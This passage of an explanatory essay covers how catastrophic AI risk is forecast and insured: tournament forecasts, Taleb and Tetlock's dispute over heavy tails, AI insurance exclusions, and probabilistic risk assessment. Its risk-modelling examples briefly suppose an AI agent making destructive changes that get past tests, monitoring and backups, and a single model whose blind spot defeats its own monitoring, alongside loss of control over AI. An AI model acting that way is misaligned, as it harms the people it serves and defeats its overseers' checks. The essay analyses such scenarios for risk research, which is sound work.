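X is the later outcome, A is the indicator, the spread is the standard deviation of the forecasters' estimates within each branch, and ε prevents division by zero. In the paper's illustration, the chance that yearly world economic growth exceeds 15% by 2045 is 45% if AI becomes strong at programming by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. With a spread of 10 percentage points, the ratio would be about 3.5. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series makes no difference to the growth forecast, so that indicator's ratio is zero. But the ratio only measures how much forecasters believe an indicator matters, so an indicator would get a high ratio if they all shared a mistaken theory that it matters.

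Karger and colleagues propose "reciprocal scoring" for questions that nobody can settle for decades. Organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast, so forecasters get feedback within days. As long as the teams can't collude, studying the question carefully should be the best way to predict what other careful people will conclude. Earlier experiments suggested that this method often produces forecasts as accurate as those made when people are asked about the event directly. However, those experiments used questions with known answers, and Karger and colleagues concede that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

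Forecasts of other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Karger is research director, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. The experts' average answer was 23%, and the report presented this as the probability of rapid progress. An expected share can differ widely from a probability, since everyone might expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" while thinking that a majority almost certainly won't. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected the wording after readers objected. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommends asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions for scoring.

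### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI tried several of these ideas in a tournament between June and October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. They first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later debated with the other group. FRI paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

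A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The figures for all causes come from FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Those for AI come from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, except the 12%, which comes from the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source in which some of the other medians are slightly wrong. By 2030, the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and of extinction at 0.0001%.

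Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly moved either side. In a later project, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them for the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all experts, gave 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

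Some of the gap may come from who took part. Readers commenting on FRI's announcement noted that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

A question's phrasing can matter even more. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when a survey asked for odds ("1 in …") rather than a percentage. An FRI employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, but that researchers had barely studied forecasts of low probabilities. If the effect on experts were a thousandth as large, it would still change their estimates a thousandfold.

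### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, none of them about a catastrophe caused by AI. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate participant groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

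Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

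The log score for these group figures averages 2.60 for the superforecasters and 1.55 for the experts. The difference is large, but all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test than to four. The forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024, so they weren't cautious about technology in general.

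Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did about one standard deviation better than individuals, but didn't beat the trend formula. FRI explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a problem for scoring forecasts of disasters, because a formula that always predicts no disaster will score very well until one happens.

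FRI had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. It compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest. In 2023, by contrast, FRI had reported that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Reciprocal scoring would have favoured the optimists, and the early results give no support for doing so. The next large group of answers is due in 2030. (How many questions it takes to rank forecasters at all is a separate difficulty.)

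AI systems now do well on ordinary forecasting questions too. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One of them ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. AI systems make it possible to ask far more questions, but for rare disasters we still lack the outcomes needed to score the forecasts.

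### Current forecasts of harm from AI

The most recent large survey is LEAP's ninth, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the probabilities respondents gave for an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies an overall chance of very roughly a third by that year. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

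The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity was higher under faster AI progress. With slow progress up to 2030, the median was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, it was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

Metaculus asks whether, before 2032, "an event precipitated by AI malfunction" will cause "at least 100 deaths and/or at least $1B 2021 USD in economic damage". In October 2025, its forecasters gave this an 80% chance. They gave 40% for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. A year earlier that forecast was 25%, according to Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters. Six members of the group gave their own probabilities of a calamity caused by AI, ranging from 1% to 40%. Samotsvety's averaging method gave 9.7%, compared with 17% for a simple average.

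Asking whether harm will exceed a fixed level makes a heavy-tailed quantity easier to forecast and score, because no single outcome can dominate the score and the probability exists even when the mean is infinite. Asking about several levels gives points on the exceedance curve.

A ladder also shows how heavy a tail the forecasters' answers imply. If events arrive at random, an 80% chance of at least one means an average of about 1.6 events, and a 40% chance means about 0.5. The Metaculus forecasts therefore imply that about a third of the events that pass the lower level also pass the higher one. The tail index is about 0.5 if events pass these levels because of deaths, and about 0.2 if they pass because of dollar losses. Either index implies an infinite mean unless something limits the harm. The forecasters may not have intended this, since they answered two separate questions.

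Probabilities on a ladder of thresholds don't show how severe events above the top threshold would be. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a thinly traded play-money market, was about how much harm an AI system would cause within three days by 2027, in thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Traders put 64% on the lowest range and only 5% on more than 100,000 deaths or $100 billion, but the average was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. The lower ranges can contribute at most about 6,000 deaths to that average, so at least 96% of it comes from the top range, where the average event would have to kill about 2.7 million people. Traders didn't have to forecast that number, and scoring their probabilities for the ranges wouldn't test it.

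Asking for quantiles has the same limit if the highest quantile requested is too low. In LEAP's rapid-progress scenario, the median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. A lognormal that matches both figures gives a 1% chance of losses above about $190 billion, while a power-law tail that matches them gives the same chance of losses above about $350 billion.

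Joining deaths and dollars with "or" creates another problem, because each pair of thresholds implies an exchange rate:

| Question | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, higher level | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Metaculus, lower level | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| MIT survey, late 2025 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

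The last row is from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey of 272 experts, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It also counts intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms, as catastrophic. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). LEAP's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an event with a threshold of only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion. An outcome with a million deaths would easily meet LEAP's threshold, so the MIT figure looks far too high next to LEAP's unless intangible harm or a different choice of experts explains the difference.

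Finally, the question writer has to decide what counts as one event. The Manifold market above uses a three-day window. Another Manifold market, *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, adds up deaths over several months if the same fault caused them. A third, *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths*, counts all the deaths that a fleet of self-driving cars causes over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Under that rule, a thousand crashes that each kill one person would count the same as one disaster that kills a thousand.

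## Limiting exposure instead of relying on forecasts

A correct forecast of whether a disaster will happen can still be little help in deciding how much to spend on preventing it, because the forecast leaves out how bad the disaster will be. Taleb thinks forecasting skill cannot make up for this, and would rather limit exposure so that people can survive the worst possible loss. He and Tetlock argued about this in print for ten years, starting as co-authors.

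### Binary forecasts and open-ended losses

*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes bets on "binary" events, which either happen or don't, such as a candidate winning an election, from "vanilla" exposures (a term from options trading), which can take many values. Someone who correctly predicts that a company will make a profit still doesn't know whether it will make $1 or $10 billion. In their historical example, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, a few observers in the early 20th century saw that the European powers might go to war, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill some twenty million people. Taleb and Tetlock warned that using binary bets to insure against open-ended losses can be disastrous.

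Suppose two AI products each have a 5% chance, in the next year, of causing an incident that costs more than $1 million. A different forecaster covers each product, and both correctly forecast 5%, so they have the same expected Brier score (0.0475) and the same expected log score. Suppose also that losses above $1 million follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3 for one product and α = 0.5 for the other, and that no loss can exceed $1 trillion.

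| | α = 3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $1 million | 5% | 5% |
| Median loss if that happens | $1.3 million | $4 million |
| Average loss if that happens | $1.5 million | $2 billion |
| Expected yearly loss from such incidents | $75,000 | $100 million |
| The same, if no loss can exceed $10 million | $75,000 | $266,000 |

The average losses differ by a factor of about 1,300, but the medians differ only threefold, so the first incident would probably not show which product was more dangerous. An index of 0.5 is close to Clauset's estimate for wars. At 0.7, nearer the estimates for cyber losses, the more dangerous product's average loss would be about $208 million, still 140 times the safer product's.

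The last row best supports Taleb's advice. If the owner of the dangerous product can cap any loss at $10 million, the gap in expected loss shrinks from 1,300-fold to less than fourfold. The forecasters' 5% is then nearly all that anyone needs to know, whereas without the cap they would also need to estimate α. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes risk management as changing the payoff rather than forecasting well.

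Taleb's examples come mostly from finance. One is a simplified version of XIV, an exchange-traded note that collapsed in February 2018. In this version, a fund earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price movement, and its managers predict that the average movement will be below 1. In a week with five movements of 1 and two days without any, the fund gains 2. In a week with one movement of 5 and six days without any, it loses 18. The average movement is 0.71 in both weeks, so the managers' prediction is correct in both.

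Greater uncertainty can even make large losses less likely while increasing the expected harm from them, so someone who tracks only the probability could wrongly conclude that the danger has nearly gone. For example, if the logarithm of a lognormal loss has a standard deviation of 1, the loss has a 31% chance of exceeding its mean, and losses that large contribute 69% of the mean. If the standard deviation rises to 4 and the mean stays the same, the chance falls to 2%, but the contribution rises to 98%.

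Taleb also uses the distinction to defend the public against psychologists, who have often found that people overestimate the chance of rare events such as floods or botulism. People asked about the chance of a flood may be thinking of its expected harm instead. Under the "80/20" Pareto distribution, the expected harm from events above a high level is about seven times the product of the chance of reaching that level and the harm at that level. A sensible answer about harm would therefore look like a sevenfold overestimate of the probability. Taleb argues this from the mathematics and offers no new experiment, so it remains a guess that people were thinking of harm.

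### The case against single forecasts

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) applied the argument to the COVID-19 pandemic. They were replying to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had complained that governments were making decisions without reliable data and later criticised the failed forecasts of the pandemic. They argued that the forecasters and their critics had made the same mistake, because a single number would have described the pandemic poorly even if it had turned out to be right.

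Heavy tails also make a forecast of the average hard to test, because averages settle slowly, if at all. For the 80/20 distribution, whose index is a little above 1, they calculate that an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations under a bell curve. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything with an index of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, and Cirillo repeats the rule in the review *Forecasting* (2020).

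Asking more experts doesn't necessarily produce a better forecast. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that their errors appear to have a very heavy tail. In simulations, averages of samples from such distributions may not converge. This is a reason not to ask a panel for its best guess at a death toll, but a much weaker reason not to ask for probabilities, since a probability can't be wrong by more than 1.

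The pandemic also illustrates where heavy tails come from. Exponential growth turns ordinary uncertainty about a growth rate into extreme uncertainty about the outcome. If cases grow at 12% a day and a modeller assumes 10%, the 60-day forecast is too low by a factor of about three. Suppose that total growth over the period is e^R, and that R has a light tail, exceeding any value r with probability e^(−λr). Then e^R exceeds x with probability x^(−λ), which is a power law with index λ.

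Ioannidis and co-authors compared the daily risk of dying from COVID-19 for people under 65 in most of the worst-hit places with the risk of driving between 13 and 101 miles a day. Taleb and colleagues reply that car crashes aren't contagious. A contagious disease and driving can pose the same daily risk to an individual, but only the disease has much chance of killing a thousand more people than usual.

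They advise acting early against risks that multiply and threaten a whole system, and demanding evidence of no harm instead of waiting for evidence of harm, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane while that is still possible. For COVID-19, they favoured quarantines for travellers, limits on events where one person could infect many, and masks. In their view, lockdowns became necessary because those less costly steps had been missed. The argument requires only that the process can grow very large and that an early response costs little by comparison, so it doesn't need an estimate of the death toll. If the early response is expensive, somebody has to weigh its cost against the danger, and the argument is much weaker.

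They do accept some estimates, because they hold that the shape of a tail is often stable even when its average is not. To support this, they drew 30 of Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics at random nine times and got similar tail indices each time. This is weaker support than they suggest, because random subsets have the same faults that Corral found in the full record.

A warning can make itself false by prompting people to act, which is a problem for anyone who scores forecasts. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, an American health official, warned that the country could reach 100,000 COVID-19 infections a day. Taleb and colleagues treat this as a statement of what might happen if nobody acted. If people had acted and infections had stayed low, a scoring rule that treated the statement as a forecast would have penalised a useful warning.

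### Tetlock's reply

The same paper called superforecasting a "masquerade" and said that using tournaments to assess tails violates elementary probability theory. Tetlock and colleagues answered that they had never tried to describe tails. They compared dismissing their results for not reaching catastrophes to dismissing a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away. They also pointed out that Taleb's *The Black Swan* had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which used the same Brier score, when they showed that political experts did badly.

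Their main argument uses signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell real signals from noise. The theory is applied here by assuming that the evidence for a threat follows one bell curve when the threat is real and another, centred lower on the scale, when it isn't. Skill is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. A forecaster raises the alarm when the evidence passes a cut-off. Tetlock and colleagues put the distance at roughly 1 for superforecasters and 0.5 for ordinary forecasters, which produces false-alarm rates of 16% and 31% when each group catches half of the real threats. Lowering the cut-off to catch 99% of real threats raises those rates to 90% and 96%. On this account, Tetlock is trying to move the curves apart, Taleb wants a lower cut-off, and there is no reason not to do both.

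Even if the same skill carried over to events far rarer than those in the tournaments, the alarms would mean something different:

| Chance of the event | Superforecasters: false alarms per correct alarm | Ordinary forecasters: false alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 320 | 620 |

Halving the number of false alarms is very valuable if every alarm closes airports. But whether 320 false alarms are acceptable for one correct one depends on how much harm the correct one prevents, so judging this requires knowing how bad the event would be. Tetlock's framework leaves policymakers to estimate that severity, which Taleb says they can't do.

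Tetlock and colleagues make a stronger objection when they argue that precaution conceals a probability judgement. Anyone can make up a story in which a new technology ruins the world. Without a way to discard the implausible ones, a strict precautionary rule lets whoever tells the worst story block a technology. Their examples are genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had already conceded that "frivolous risk claims" exist, and had limited their rule to systemic risks from processes that multiply. But that limit doesn't exclude the best-known story about the collider, a runaway process in which it creates a black hole that grows until it swallows the Earth. People dismiss that story because physicists consider it extremely improbable.

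Tetlock's side also conceded that their methods may add little for very rare events, and that the usual measure of accuracy in signal detection becomes unstable, and eventually meaningless, under heavy tails. They agreed that studying tails requires forecasts of whole distributions instead of yes-or-no answers, and that governments should do much more to prepare for systemic risks.

### The 2023 rejoinder

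In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues reject Tetlock's claim that the 2013 paper recognised the two programmes as complementary. Taleb reads it as making the exact opposite point, and says this is why he refused to take part in IARPA's tournaments. The 2013 paper's abstract, at least, emphasises the differences.

The rejoinder sets out the disagreement in one equation. Let P_K be the chance that a loss exceeds K. The expected loss from events above K is then

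G_K = K × P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with x running from K to infinity.

The first term is the probability multiplied by the loss at the threshold, and a forecast of P_K supplies only this part. The second term adds up the chances of exceeding every higher level. For a Pareto tail with α = 1.1, it is ten times the first term, and at α = 1 or below it is infinite.

The equation also supports Tetlock's use of tournaments, because its second term consists entirely of exceedance probabilities, which forecasters estimate in tournaments. Taleb objected in 2020 that matching an open-ended loss would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets, but the series is finite if the loss is capped. Capping the loss and asking for probabilities work better together than either does alone. For example, suppose the owner of the dangerous product in the earlier example can limit any loss to $1 billion. Correct probabilities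 for losses above $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and just under $1 billion would place the expected yearly loss between $2.1 million and $6.4 million. The true figure is $3.1 million.

The rejoinder's new result concerns how errors in a probability affect the level calculated from it. Under a Pareto tail, the level that has a probability P of being exceeded is proportional to P^(−1/α), so when P is small, a modest error in it can mean a large error in the level. Taleb and colleagues describe uncertainty about P with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. They show that the average implied level is infinite unless α is greater than 1/a. For example, if a = 1 and b = 99, the probability averages 1% with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The average implied level is then infinite at α = 1, and at α = 1.1 it is about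 ten times the level given by putting 1% into the formula.

The result is correct, but it applies only when someone fixes the probability and asks for the level, as Karger and colleagues propose to do by asking what death toll has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. Most tournaments fix the level and ask for the probability, so the error stays bounded. The infinite average also comes from the small weight that such a beta distribution puts on probabilities very close to zero. Ordinary errors have a milder effect. If the stated probability is twice the true one, the implied level is too low by a factor of 1.9 at α = 1.1, and by a factor of four at α = 0.5.

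The rest of the exchange was less productive. Tetlock and colleagues had challenged Taleb to publish the returns of his investment strategy against market crashes. Taleb and colleagues replied that a single track record is unscientific evidence, but then asked why the superforecasters weren't rich if they were so good. They accepted that forecasting probabilities makes sense for sports and elections, but asked whether moving the estimate for a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. It probably wouldn't, but Tetlock's example, a thought experiment about the president in 2019, used a much larger change, from 1% to 10%. Still, a thought experiment isn't evidence, and the request for evidence that better probabilities lead to better decisions about catastrophes is fair.

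### When pooling makes things worse

Insurers had to deal with extreme losses long before this dispute, and their basic tool is pooling. Suppose a hundred firms face independent losses and agree to split the total equally. With ordinary losses, each firm's payment becomes far more predictable.

When losses are heavy-tailed, a very large total comes mainly from one very large loss. So for a firm's share to exceed some high level x, one of the hundred firms has to lose about 100x. Each firm is 100^α times less likely to lose 100x than to lose x, but any of the hundred could have such a loss. Joining the pool therefore multiplies a firm's chance of paying more than x by about 100^(1−α).

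| Tail index of the losses | Chance of a very large payment after joining the pool |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 times smaller |
| 1.1 | 1.6 times smaller |
| 1 | about the same |
| 0.7 | 4 times larger |
| 0.5 | 10 times larger |

When the tail index is below 1, the mean loss is infinite and pooling mostly exposes each member to everyone else's disasters. Chen, Embrechts and Wang show that for independent Pareto losses this holds at every level of payment, not just very high ones. Their *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* works out the consequences for a market. In the model, firms with such losses refuse to share them with each other, but may still gain by passing them to an outsider who has none.

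Policy limits can make pooling workable again. If a hundred independent losses with α = 0.5 each exceed $1 million and can reach $1 trillion, the standard deviation of their total is about 1.8 times its mean. If the insurer pays at most $10 million on each loss, the standard deviation of its total payout is about 7% of the mean, which is low enough for it to do business.

An insurer can choose a cap on its losses without forecasting them, by asking how much it can afford to lose. If it sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $10 million each, it can't lose more than $10 billion on them, however heavy the tail is. It still needs a forecast to set the premium, but that forecast doesn't depend on how far losses might exceed $10 million. The limit doesn't reduce the harm, though. Losses above $10 million fall on the policyholder, or on people the policyholder has injured and can't compensate. Other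 ways of limiting exposure do reduce the harm itself, such as a quarantine that stops an epidemic.

### AI exclusions and limits in 2026

This arrangement works less well for AI because one fault can trigger many policies at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. The 1,000 policies above would cost the insurer a fairly steady amount each year if their losses were independent, but a defect in a shared model could cost it the full $10 billion in one week. The paper therefore recommends that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers.

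Many insurers have begun to exclude much more than that. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information.

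Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND read insurers' filings with state regulators for a report published in September 2026. Hinton (2026) describes their findings in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Some insurers exclude AI. Berkley's exclusion is so broad that it would bar a claim against an executive who exaggerated what the company's AI could do. Others explicitly cover AI. Munich Re, for example, insures developers and users against poor model performance, bias and false output. The largest group has not addressed AI, so its policies neither include nor exclude AI losses. Romanosky and Robinson inferred the size of this group by elimination. They have no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO wording, although ISO's forms in general appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies.

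Leaving AI unmentioned in its policies is the worst choice for an insurer that wants to cap its losses. Each policy still has a limit, but the insurer doesn't know which policies a court would apply to an AI incident, so it doesn't know which limits to add up. Romanosky and Robinson name several ways in which many claims could arrive together. For example, attackers could exploit the same weakness in many systems, or a court ruling could suddenly make a common practice unlawful for thousands of companies. For a policyholder, a policy that doesn't mention AI might still pay out, but a dispute is more likely.

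Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect these worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they predict that explicit cover will grow as it did for cyber risk, where it is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The comparison is reasonable for everyday claims but less reassuring for catastrophes, since insurers haven't yet had to pay for a cyber event as large as the AI catastrophes people worry about. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that insures AI, also expect the market to grow, and think that cover for a single enterprise could reach billions of dollars by 2030. They doubt that insurers can reach that level by collecting claims data, because the technology changes faster than the data accumulate. They would set premiums partly by testing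 how the insured system performs.

The developers face the same gap. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic acknowledges "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also warns that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers have the capacity or expertise to cover (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The warning is weak evidence that such an incident is likely, because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic has presumably tried to buy it. The company's policies also didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits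 a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

Sellers adds that Anthropic has agreed to uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit. Taleb says nobody should write this kind of contract where a catastrophe is possible. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than the $100 billion of damage in LEAP's question about a major AI event. But it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so the money isn't a reserve against disasters.

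Trout and colleagues suggest covering losses too large for the ordinary market with catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer owned jointly by the leading AI developers. The mutual would have few members, many of them exposed to the same kinds of failure. If the losses have an infinite mean, pooling them would make the members worse off unless the mutual capped its payments and left a government or the victims to bear the rest.

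## Building the estimate from causes and scenarios

Fitting a tail and capping a loss both leave out how the loss would come about. Some researchers think this omission matters most for AI, because the worst event may need a capability that no model had when the past incidents happened. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that a loss of control over an AI system is unprecedented by definition. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) add that an AI system, unlike most hardware, can find ways to fail that its designers didn't anticipate. If so, a curve fitted to even a complete record of small incidents could miss the worst events entirely.

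A catastrophe without precedent can still consist of steps that have happened many times. Nuclear engineers relied on this in the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. They couldn't wait for enough meltdowns to calculate an average, so they broke a meltdown into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale attempt to do this for a complex engineered system. The method, called probabilistic risk assessment, is now standard in several dangerous industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that its use for the most advanced AI is still limited.

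### From a scenario to a probability

An assessment starts with a scenario. Suppose an AI agent maintains a payment company's software and could destroy customer records. For that to happen within a year, the agent must make a destructive change, the tests must miss it, the monitoring system must fail to stop it, and the backup must fail. The assessor estimates the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the four probabilities. A severity distribution describes how much damage would follow if all four steps happened.

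A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose the backup fails if the copy is damaged (a 6% chance) or if the staff can't load it in time (4%). The tree joins these causes with an "OR" gate, and if they are independent, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96, or about 10%. If the backup failed only when both problems occurred, an "AND" gate would multiply the two probabilities to give 0.24%. An event tree works forwards from the first failure and branches at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works.

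The probabilities at each step are uncertain. Suppose the experts think the probability of each of the four steps is equally likely to be 2%, 10% or 50%. The median at each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1 in 10,000. The mean at each step is 20.7%, so if the four uncertainties are independent, the mean of the product is 20.7% to the fourth power, or about 1 in 550. The assessor should state this second figure, which is 18 times the first, because it averages over all the values the experts consider possible.

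Assessors usually find this mean by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This example has only 81 equally likely combinations. The five that have at least three steps at 50% and none at 2% supply about three-quarters of the mean. The mean is higher than the results of 66 of the 81 combinations.

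The width of the experts' ranges therefore matters as much as their best guesses. If the low and high values were 5% and 20% instead of 2% and 50%, the medians would stay the same, but the chance of the whole chain happening would fall to about 1 in 5,400.

### Expert estimates and benchmark scores

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, adapts the method to AI. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The report calculates expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. It first estimates these factors for a world without useful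 AI, using case studies and security data, and then estimates how AI would change them.

The team represented an AI system's benchmark score by the hardest task the system could solve. They used Cybench, which has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and selected five from each benchmark. For each selected task, the experts imagined an AI system that could reliably solve everything up to that difficulty, then estimated the factor for attackers with full access to that system. For a risk model with ten factors, each expert made 50 estimates.

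The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave estimates for only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and revised their answers. This procedure is called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) and is meant to reduce overconfidence. It can take up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, so for the other eight the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, give estimates in the roles of five invented experts.

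In seven of the nine risk models, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than with no AI. It was higher still with an AI system that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor drove the increase across the models.

In the ransomware model, the language model's simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. Their distribution was also so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the results, as it does in the four-step chain.

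In the two exceptions, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states, current AI appeared to lower the risk. One reason was that the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers. The other was that its ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the no-AI estimate, which lowered the mean. At least part of the apparent fall therefore comes from how the language model expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues call all their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

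In the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors trace paths forwards from what a system can do and backwards from possible harms. They then place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in bands that span orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact numbers. Bands avoid false precision, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If an assessor can only place each of three factors within a tenfold range, their product can vary a thousandfold.

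### Shared causes and Bayesian networks

If the same AI model writes the payment company's software, tests it and monitors it, one blind spot can cause several safeguards to fail at once. Suppose a single hidden condition sets all four probabilities in the chain to 2%, all to 10% or all to 50%, with each case equally likely. The median is still 1 in 10,000, but the mean rises to 1 in 48, about 11 times what it would be if the steps were independent.

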